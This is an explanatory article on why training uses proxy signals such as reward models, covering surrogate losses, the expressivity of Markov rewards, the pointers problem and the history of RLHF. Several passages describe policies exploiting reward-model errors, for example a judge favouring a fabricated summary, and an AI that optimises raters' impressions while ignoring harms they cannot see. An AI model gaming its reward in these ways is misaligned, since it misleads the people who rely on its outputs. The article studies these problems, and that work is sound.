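# Differentiable Training Signals for Intended Goals, and the Learned Proxies Used in Their Place

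## Intended goals, training signals and proxies

The *intended goal* of training a machine-learning system is usually something its developers cannot state as a formula, such as a summary that is faithful to its document, a car that drives safely, or code that does what its user meant. Training, however, uses only a single number, the *training signal*, to work out each adjustment to the system. The standard methods need this signal to be *differentiable*, meaning that it has a well-defined slope, so that a small change in the input gives a predictable small change in the output. When the intended goal is not available in that form, developers optimise a measurable score instead, called a *proxy*.

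For language models, the best-known proxy is a *reward model*, a second neural network that learns from people's choices between outputs to score new ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is built around this model. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as a response to problems that are hard to specify and calls its reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

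### How training works

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, its *parameters*, written together as θ. A *loss* L(θ) measures how badly the network does on some examples, lower being better. The *gradient* of the loss, ∇L(θ), lists for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. *Gradient descent* moves each parameter a small step the other way and then repeats:

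θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size. The rule uses the slope of L, and no term in it represents what anyone wants. Where the slope is zero, the parameters don't change.

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. A program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the first stage of training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token in existing text. This loss varies smoothly with θ, so gradient descent can minimize it directly.

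Reinforcement learning describes the same model as a *policy*, π(y|x), which is a probability distribution over outputs given an input. It replaces the loss with a *reward* r(x, y), where higher is better. Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average over outputs weighted by their probability under the policy. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) treats rewards as a generalisation of losses. A reward need not be differentiable, and using one doesn't require knowing the best answer in advance.

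Because the reward in RLHF is a proxy, developers usually hold the policy near a reference model, the one from which this stage of training started. They measure the distance between the two with the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence):

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], summed over all outputs y

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts weight on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The usual objective, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set out in this form, is the expected score minus a charge for distance:

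expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the *KL penalty*, weighted by the coefficient β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, justifies the penalty on statistical grounds. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model learned to judge. Without it, optimising for reward can collapse the policy onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while performance on the intended goal falls.

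### Three claims about a goal

The claim that a goal "can be a training signal" may mean that a function expressing the goal exists, that someone can write this function down or at least compute its values, or that the function gives a gradient that training can use. These three claims are easy to confuse, and they need quite different evidence.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives a short proof that a reward function for aligned behaviour exists. Let H be the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) that count as aligned. If H is not empty, define a function that gives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to H. Any policy that is optimal for this function then stays within H with probability 1. The proof takes H as given, although nobody can list its members. The paper explicitly leaves open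 whether a reward model can represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and whether the trained system ends up close enough to H.

For most goals, the obstacle is writing them down as a function. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses the example of driving, where the true objective is to drive safely and comfortably, and nobody knows how to express that fully as a loss. Imitating human drivers is a natural proxy, but many people roll through stop signs, and a good imitator will too. Worse, a model can lower its average imitation loss by predicting routine trajectories slightly better while handling rare hazards less safely, because rare hazards contribute little to the average. Mathematics is an exception, because when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker computes exactly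 what the developers want.

Many goals fall between driving and proof. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of a program's running time, which anyone can measure but no formula can give, because it depends on the physical hardware. Human preference is similar in that a person can often say which of two summaries is better without being able to state the rule behind the choice. So "computable" may mean only that values can be obtained one at a time, with some effort and with any errors in the measurement.

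A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still provide almost no gradient. Razin and colleagues show that this happens when it gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, averaged over the training prompts. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can therefore improve the true reward faster. Their proof of that comparison assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with it. Whether a gradient is usable also depends on the policy, since they show that the same reward model can work well for one policy and give another a gradient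 close to zero.

A training signal can also be differentiable without matching the intended goal. A reward model, for example, is a neural network, so a program can differentiate its scores with respect to its numerical inputs no matter how poorly those scores match the goal.

### Where the slope disappears

Some judgements have only two outcomes, such as whether a program passes its test or whether a label is right. A score based on such a judgement is a step function of the model's parameters, flat except where it jumps. Jaeger and Geiger point out that a step function does have a derivative almost everywhere, but the derivative is zero, so it gives gradient descent neither a direction nor a distance. They use "non-differentiable" loosely to cover both this case and functions that have no derivative at all.

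A smoother judge would not be enough for a language model, because its output consists of discrete tokens. A slight change in θ changes the token probabilities slightly, but the text sampled from them either stays the same or changes to a different word. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a safety score with a differentiable judge and avoids this problem by feeding the judge continuous blends of tokens instead of real ones. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that such blends are unlike the inputs the reward model was trained on.

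Sometimes the consequences depend on parts of the world that nobody can differentiate. The speed of a program depends on a processor, the comfort of a drive on other traffic, and the usefulness of advice on what its reader does next. A developer can observe each result but has no equations for computing its gradient with respect to θ. The same problem arises with human judges, since no derivative of a person's ranking with respect to the text is available.

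A single task can present all of these obstacles. For example, an AI agent that writes and runs a program emits tokens, acts on a machine and receives a pass or a fail. Training is still possible because the expected reward can vary smoothly with θ even when no single reward does. *Score-function gradients* exploit this using only the values of the reward.

### An ordinary proxy: hinge loss

People were substituting convenient scores for the real one long before language models. For example, a linear classifier can be used to sort messages into two groups, spam and legitimate mail. It computes a number z from the features of a message and predicts +1 if z is positive and −1 if z is negative. The intended goal is to make few mistakes. This goal is easy to write as a function, the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for each error and 0 otherwise. Anyone with labelled data can compute it.

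Only the gradient is missing. Grosse, in *Lecture 1, Part 3*, a set of teaching notes on classifiers, asks what happens to the 0–1 loss after a very small change to one parameter. Unless an example lies exactly on the boundary, its prediction does not change, so the loss does not change either, and gradient descent "will go nowhere". The remedy is a *surrogate loss*, a function that developers trust less but can optimise more easily. With t for the correct label, +1 or −1, the *hinge loss* is

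max(0, 1 − t·z)

The hinge loss is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary with t·z of 1 or more. It is 0.5 for an example on the correct side but closer to the boundary, at t·z = 0.5, and 4 for one far on the wrong side, at t·z = −3. Because the hinge loss is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, a low average hinge loss guarantees a low error rate.

Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, made this kind of substitution for a second reason, which is that finding the boundary with the fewest training errors is in general NP-complete. No efficient method is known for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists expect none. Cortes and Vapnik instead minimised the sum of the deviations, which can be done efficiently.

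The drawback is that the hinge loss depends on how far wrong an example is, while the goal depends only on whether it is wrong. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, construct a one-dimensional case in which this difference is ruinous. A hundred points are enough to show the effect. Suppose 45 positive examples lie at +0.05 and 45 negative ones at −0.05, while ten more run against the pattern, with five positives at −1 and five negatives at +1. The sensible rule, "positive to the right of zero", makes 10 mistakes. As the scoring function z = x, it has a total hinge loss of 105.5, and no rescaling brings it below 100. The reversed rule, z = −x, has a total of 94.5, the lowest that any linear rule can reach. It gets the 90 near points wrong and the ten distant ones right, because the distant points add so much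 loss under the sensible rule.

How much this matters depends on the data. If some linear rule classifies all but a fraction ν of the points correctly with margin M, Ben-David and colleagues show that minimising the hinge loss gives an error rate of at most (1/M + 1)ν. In the example this bound is 2.1, which is above 100% and so guarantees nothing, but the bound is useful when the margin is wide and the exceptions are few. They also prove that no other convex (bowl-shaped) loss can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor of two in the worst case. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) derives a general relation between the risk under a surrogate loss and the risk under the 0–1 loss, though such results apply mainly to models flexible enough to contain the best possible classifier.

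In everyday use, training on a surrogate often lowers performance only slightly. Jaeger and Geiger trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and reached 95.1% accuracy with the usual surrogate, cross-entropy. The same network reached 95.4% when they trained it to predict the accuracy reward itself, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This second method still minimises a smooth quantity, the squared error of the prediction.

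A gap between goal and signal is therefore not peculiar to AI alignment, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start from the hinge loss. But after training, a classifier's developer can count its mistakes on labelled examples and immediately spot a reversed rule. Developers of driving or summarising systems lack this advantage. Nobody can count failures to "drive safely and comfortably" in the same way without first choosing another measure, which may have gaps of its own.

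### Four summaries of one document

An invented example illustrates the later arguments with numbers. A language model has to summarise a document and can produce only four outputs. Each output has a base probability, which is how often the model writes it before any reinforcement learning. It also has a true value, which is how well it serves the intended goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and a proxy score, which a learned judge assigns.

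| Summary | Base probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Vague | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Padded | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fabricated | 0.01 | 0 | 1.0 |

The judge rewards confident detail, so it gives its highest score to the fabricated summary, which is full of precise names and figures that do not appear in the document. It ranks the other three summaries correctly. Weighted by the base probabilities, the mean true value is 0.443 and the mean proxy score is 0.422, so the judge looks a little strict on the base model's ordinary output. Its only serious error is its score for the fabricated summary, which the base model writes once in a hundred attempts.

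## Theory: which goals a reward function can express

The true values of the four summaries already form a reward function, with one number for each text the model can write. Reinforcement learning also covers longer tasks, in which a system (the *agent*) observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an *action*, arrives in a new state and repeats. The standard reward for such tasks is a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. It is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action and not on anything earlier. The agent's score for the whole task is the *return*, in which a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards:

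R(s₁, a₁) + γ R(s₂, a₂) + γ² R(s₃, a₃) + …

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number received step by step. If the hypothesis is true, a suitable reward function exists for every goal. Whether a training signal has to express a goal in order to instil it is a separate question.

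### When the hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are complete records of what the agent observed and did. Because neither the agent nor the world is fully predictable, the preferences also cover lotteries over histories. A Markov reward can reproduce such preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

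- *Completeness*. Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Having no view isn't allowed.
- *Transitivity*. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*. If B lies between A and C in the person's preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
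- *Temporal γ-indifference*. Placing the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1. The extra step may weaken the preference or erase it, but it can't reverse it.

Without temporal γ-indifference, the list is the classical one of von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem guarantees a utility function u whose expected value matches the preferences. Temporal γ-indifference then breaks this utility into steps. Write t·A for the history A with step t in front. The condition amounts to

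u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. The equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A), which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The discount may differ from step to step, so the theorem covers both tasks that end and tasks that run indefinitely.

Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. Suppose a courier firm wants to earn as much as possible with no more than one late parcel a day on average. Plan A earns 10 with one late parcel, and plan B earns 20 with two, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose each plan is mixed half and half with staying at home, which earns nothing and delivers nothing late. The mixture with A earns 5, and the mixture with B earns 10 and stays within the limit, with one late parcel on average. The firm now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and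 colleagues use a similar small example to show that hard constraints on averages can also violate continuity.

### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already shown that Markov rewards cannot express some simple tasks. They considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the sequences of states and actions an agent might go through. For each, they proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks.

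Two states and two actions are enough for a proof. Imagine a program that has to spell "colour" and then "centre", each in either the British or the American way. Either convention will do, but mixing them is wrong. The state is the word currently being spelled. Let b₁ and a₁ be the rewards for the British and the American spelling of "colour", and b₂ and a₂ those for "centre", with any discount already included. The four policies have these returns:

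| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| British both times | b₁ + b₂ |
| American both times | a₁ + a₂ |
| British, then American | b₁ + a₂ |
| American, then British | a₁ + b₂ |

The two consistent policies together use each of the four rewards once, and so do the two mixed policies, so both pairs have the same total. If both consistent policies are optimal, each earns the maximum, m, and the mixed policies earn 2m between them. Neither mixed policy can earn more than m, so both earn exactly m and are also optimal. Therefore, no choice of rewards makes only the two consistent policies optimal.

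The result doesn't depend on visiting each state once. Under any Markov reward, a policy is optimal if it takes a best action in every state it reaches, and the best actions in one state don't depend on what the policy does in the other. If "always the first action" and "always the second action" are both optimal and both reach both states, then either action is best in either state, so any mixture is optimal. If one of these policies never reaches the second state, changing its action there has no effect, so the resulting mixed policy is also optimal.

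The spelling task violates temporal γ-indifference, one of the five conditions. "Centre" is better than "center" after "colour" but worse after "color", so the earlier choice reverses the preference about the later one. Abel and colleagues also give a less troubling counterexample, a task that requires a particular action in a state the agent never enters. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by comparing policies only by the histories they produce.

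Inexpressible tasks also occur among randomly generated ones. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets at each setting. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward existed for only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The test efficiently solves a system of linear inequalities and either returns a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. But it needs a full description of the environment and the task, and its answer may not carry over from single environments to a group of them, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them.

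### Trade-offs, risk and what could have happened

Reward functions can express fewer goals if they must rank all policies correctly, not just have the right optimum. Skalse and Abate (2024) use this stricter standard in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. Making one fixed policy optimal is almost trivial, since a developer can reward whatever action that policy takes in each state.

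Many goals combine several objectives, as when a taxi should be safe, punctual and economical. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of them. For example, suppose three policies have expected scores on two objectives of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). A developer who judges each policy by its worse score puts the balanced one first. No weighted sum can rank it above both of the others, because with weights w₁ and w₂ they earn w₁ and w₂, and the balanced policy earns the average of the two. Apart from degenerate cases, the same theorem rules out giving one objective absolute priority over another, ranking policies by how many targets they meet, and maximising one score subject to a minimum on another.

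Attitudes to risk cause a similar difficulty. A cautious developer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe such caution by applying a concave function, such as the logarithm, to the payoff. Skalse and Abate asked whether one Markov reward's return could equal such a function of another's. They considered all conceivable infinite histories and discount factors of at least 0.5. In that setting, two Markov rewards that rank the histories identically have returns that differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, so one return cannot be a strictly concave function of the other.

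In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the developer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second strategy is better, but it requires remembering the first reward.

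The third kind of goal that Skalse and Abate examine, which they call *modal*, concerns what an agent *could* do, such as always remaining able to return to the starting point. In one known environment, a developer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But no single reward works for every environment unless the modal element makes no real difference. Listing the states by hand also defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent learn in environments that nobody has mapped.

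A goal with no equivalent single reward may still have a gradient usable for training. Let J₁, …, J_k be a policy's expected returns on k separate rewards, and suppose a smooth function U(J₁, …, J_k) expresses the desired trade-off. By the chain rule, the gradient of U is the sum of the gradients of the J's, each multiplied by the partial derivative of U with respect to that J. Skalse and Abate suggest training on this gradient, for example with a smoothed version of the worst-score rule.

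### Rewards over whole histories

The standard reply to the Markov results is to let the reward depend on everything that has happened. Given a utility u over histories, a developer can define the reward for a new step t after history h as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When the rewards are added up over a task, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the complete history. As Bowling and colleagues point out, this construction needs only the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, not temporal γ-indifference. It solves the spelling problem by giving a reward of 1 at the second word if its spelling matches the first. It doesn't help the courier firm, whose preferences violate independence and so have no such utility function.

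The spelling reward needs only one earlier choice from the history. *Reward machines* track a few relevant events like this with a small set of internal states. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares them with other ways of specifying goals, and proves that reward machines and a form of temporal logic can express an ordering of the "different action in each state" type that Markov rewards cannot. A reward can also stay Markov but have several components. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies, some reward of this kind can characterise it.

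A reward that can depend on the whole history in any way is hard to learn. If each step can go ten ways, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, and experience with one need not reveal anything about another. Abel and colleagues give this growth in the number of histories as one reason for studying Markov rewards. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a utility over arbitrary histories is very hard to infer from behaviour. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, the shopper may like apples, or may have a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but only the first helps predict what the shopper will buy next week. Some utilities also take too much computation to evaluate. A person could prefer road networks that permit a round trip below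 a certain cost, but checking whether a given network qualifies is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard.

### Scoring complete outputs

Reward models for language models usually score a finished text, so the Markov restriction doesn't apply. If length is capped, the number of possible texts is finite, and any complete ranking of them, including ties, can be written as a table of scores. Such a table can express a preference for consistent spelling by giving every consistently spelled text a high score.

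The table can also express a cautious attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate note an exception to their result for tree-shaped environments, where the agent never returns to an earlier state. There the developer can make the return follow any curve. Skalse and Abate consider the exception minor because using it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. But a model writing a single text is in such an environment, since each token makes the text longer, and the developer knows this environment in detail, since it only appends the token.

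For this kind of task, the difficulty is therefore obtaining the rewards. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible 1,000-token texts. People can judge only a tiny fraction of them, so a reward model has to estimate the rewards for the rest.

A ranking would not be enough anyway, because expected reward depends on the distances between the values. Suppose one model always writes the vague summary, and another writes the accurate summary 60% of the time and the fabricated one 40% of the time. With the true values given earlier, the first model averages 0.5 and the second 0.6. If the fabricated summary is worth −1 instead of 0, the ranking of the four summaries is unchanged, but the second model's average drops to 0.2, below the first model's. Choices between pairs of outputs reveal these distances only under further assumptions about how people choose.

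Some goals concern the distribution of outputs rather than individual outputs. For example, a developer may want two equally good answers to appear equally often. A reward function that scores each answer individually cannot make this even mixture the unique optimum. The mixture receives the average of the two scores, and always giving the higher-scoring answer receives at least as much. Expressing such a goal requires a term that depends on the policy's probabilities, such as the KL penalty.

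### The pointers problem

All of these results assume that a person already has preferences over histories or outputs, and they address whether numbers can reproduce those preferences. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, questions that starting point in *The Pointers Problem*. He argues that human values are a function of *latent variables*, which are things in a person's model of the world that the person doesn't observe directly. For instance, a parent wants a child to be happy but sees only smiles and school reports.

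Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. The person would prefer the world without it, but is unlikely to notice it in the pictures and so ranks the two worlds about equally. The AI could point out the difference only if it already treated that difference as important. *the pointers problem distilled*, a short restatement, concludes that an AI that learns only from such rankings will optimise people's estimates of how good a world is, and so will give no weight to suffering they can't see.

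The objection applies to Bowling and colleagues' assumption that when a designer sets a goal for a separate agent, the goal is defined over the histories the designer observes. Under this assumption, two worlds that look identical to the designer count as equally good, but the person in Wentworth's example does not regard them as equal.

One answer is to change what the histories contain. The theorem doesn't depend on what a step records, and Bowling and colleagues describe a special case in which the designer sees the true state of the environment. A utility function over true states may well exist, in which case the pointers problem is again a lack of access, this time to the function's inputs. This answer works less well when someone values a thing that exists only in their model of the world. If a person wants their ancestors' spirits to be at peace and there are no spirits, no state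 of the world makes this true or false, and a developer has to decide what the wish should mean before any function can represent it.

More practically, an AI may acquire the relevant concepts by learning from people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models, by imitating human text, may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words, such as "helpful", though they doubt that this is enough on its own. Developers could then try to train on the concept itself rather than its visible signs. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up post, warns that discussions of the subject mix several related issues, including whether an AI has a concept that matches the human one and whether developers can make training select it. An AI may have the concept even if developers have no way to select it. For example, "no genocide" and "no genocide in the pictures" agree on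 every case the people giving feedback can check, so their feedback cannot separate the two.

Paul de Font-Reaulx is more hopeful about how much a limited sample can reveal. People care about far more than their actions can show, but in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* he argues that human values have a structure that could make the rest predictable. If he is right, an AI could infer from someone's reaction to visible cruelty what they would think of hidden cruelty. That would help the AI evaluate facts it already knows, but it wouldn't settle how training can reward an AI for acting on facts that its judges never see.

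### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Sometimes a person can't rank two options even when they know all the facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. Someone may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equally good. If the options were equally good, an extra hundred dollars in one country would make it the better choice, and for many people it would not. A single number per option can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Preferences like these violate completeness, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found them in real people.

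Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that a preference only orders two options and leaves out the reasons behind the choice. Two people may both choose an accurate summary over a padded one, the first because it is accurate and the second because it is short. Their recorded choices are the same, but they would disagree about a long and accurate summary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values, and that a model must include those values to extend to new cases in ways people would endorse. They would rather align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

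A well-known argument for complete preferences is the *money pump*. Suppose Ana has option A plus a hundred dollars, and has no preference between that and option B. She swaps it for B. She has no preference between B and A alone either, so she swaps again and ends up with A but not the hundred dollars. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has developed this into an argument that rational preferences must be complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on a reply by Elliott Thornley, which Petersen later formalised. Ana can avoid the loss by following one additional rule, which is never to accept something worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule she refuses the second swap, and her preferences can stay incomplete. The reply seems to answer the money pump, but the rule requires her to remember her earlier choices, which a Markov reward doesn't allow for.

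Another defence is to replace people's actual preferences with those they would have if they knew more and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It corrects for ignorance, but it gives no guidance when someone's values change for reasons other than learning, because neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed. This can happen when a person in an oppressive situation adapts by wanting less.

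Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that a single score fairly represents people's preferences in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking homework, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Much of the data behind reward models is of this type, since raters judge how well a response follows an instruction, not how good it is for someone's life as a whole. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect the resulting scores to be a reasonable guide within that context and a poor one outside it.

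Even when a person's preferences are incomplete, a developer can often fill the gaps without contradicting any preference the person does have. A scalar reward is one way to fill them, but it settles questions that the person has left open, and a system trained on it will settle them the same way each time. This hardly matters when the choice is between two adequate summaries. But an assistant that advised millions of people on whether to emigrate, using one fixed trade-off between freedom and security, would push all of them in the same direction.

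## Reward models: learning the score from human choices

People often find it hard to score texts consistently, but easier to choose the better of two. Reward models therefore usually learn their scores from such choices.

### From choices to scores

Developers start with a set of prompts. The language model writes two or more outputs for each prompt, and a rater picks the better output from a pair. To turn these picks into scores, developers assume a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a rater chooses output A over output B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

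P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings predict chess results in much the same way. On this scale, the proxy scores in the earlier summary example would mean that raters choose the accurate summary over the vague one 62% of the time, and the fabricated summary over the accurate one 52% of the time.

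Developers then fit the reward model by *maximum likelihood*, adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the rule. When a rater chooses A over B, the loss is −log P(A chosen over B). Gradient descent raises r(A) and lowers r(B), and the size of the gradient for each score equals the probability the rule gave to B being chosen. The gradient is therefore 0.1 if the reward model gave A a 90% chance, and 0.8 if it gave A a 20% chance. When 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the gradients cancel out once r(A) − r(B) reaches log(73/27), or about 1.

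A rater's choice is discrete, but its probability under the rule varies smoothly with the reward model's scores, so gradient descent can fit the scores to the choices. The logarithmic loss is a surrogate for the number of pairs the reward model ranks wrongly, which is a step function like the 0–1 loss.

In the last step, developers train the policy to raise its expected score, usually with a KL penalty.

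### A backflip from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this method could train deep neural networks with a practical amount of human feedback. The paper focused on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Its best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

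The rater watched two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers discarded pairs that couldn't be compared. The policy kept practising while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model updated its scores to fit their answers. After 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. They also trained another simulated robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and a driving-game agent to keep level with other cars with about 1,300.

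A backflip has no official score, so Christiano and colleagues also tested their method on standard tasks that do have one, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons gave results close to those of training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The agent matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

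Christiano and colleagues also tried an artificial rater on the robotics tasks, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward. An agent trained on a reward learned from 1,400 of these choices did slightly better than one trained directly on the true reward. They suggest the learned reward may have been easier to follow because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. A learned score can therefore be a better training signal than the exact goal, at least when the rater makes no mistakes.

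The number of comparisons affects the result. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used the method as a baseline for a rival technique. With 350 pieces of feedback instead of 900, the baseline produced a single backflip.

The official rewards for the robotics tasks included a penalty for large torques (twisting forces at the joints). A person watching a clip can't see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. This was sensible for their experiment, but their results therefore don't show how well the method works when the goal includes avoiding something raters can't see, the case that worries Wentworth in the pointers problem.

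Christiano and colleagues also tested having an artificial rater give all its feedback at the start. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and the rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from early play, and the policy then moved on to behaviour that the rater had never compared. The researchers concluded that human raters also need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

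### Tasks that people cannot judge unaided

A year later, Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general approach to making AI systems do what their users intend. The reward model learns from the user what to achieve, and the agent works out how to achieve it by reinforcement learning. The approach assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If both assumptions hold, users can train an agent to do things they can't do themselves.

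The second assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, because checking the answer is as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. But some results are hard for anyone to judge directly, such as a change to a large computer network or a new gene released into an ecosystem.

For these tasks they proposed *recursive reward modelling*. The user first trains an agent on a task simple enough to judge. That agent then helps the user judge the work of a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read every draft. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train an assistant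 for each with ordinary reward modelling.

Leike and colleagues use an analogy from computer science to support the idea that checking is often much easier than doing. Finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. The analogy makes the idea plausible, but doesn't show that it holds for novels or ecosystems, where there is no agreed checking procedure.

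The proposal also leaves open whether errors build up from one agent to the next. If the user forgets to assign some aspect of the evaluation to an assistant, the new agent may handle that aspect in any way. Leike and colleagues suggest training another agent to look for such omissions. They present the approach as a research direction with no guarantee of success, and say its greatest weakness may be that agents exploit errors in the reward model. They also set aside the questions of whose preferences the agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences.

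### Reward models for language models

In language-model training, reward modelling usually comes after a stage in which the model imitates example answers. Developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to pairs of chosen and rejected responses, then optimise the policy against it with a KL penalty. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study by NVIDIA researchers, describes this as the typical pipeline. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. By 2026, many developers combined reward models with verifiable rewards and rubrics.

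Sun and colleagues distinguish an "Ideal Goal", such as being helpful, honest and harmless, from a "Formalized Goal" that approximates it, such as the preferences of a group of annotators. Their experiments test only how well different algorithms reach the formalized goal. Because human raters are expensive, they use an existing reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true judge. For each of 120,000 prompts, the language model writes several responses, and the researchers label the highest-scoring one "chosen" and a random one "rejected". This is a clean way to compare algorithms, but it can't measure how far the judge's scores are from the ideal goal.

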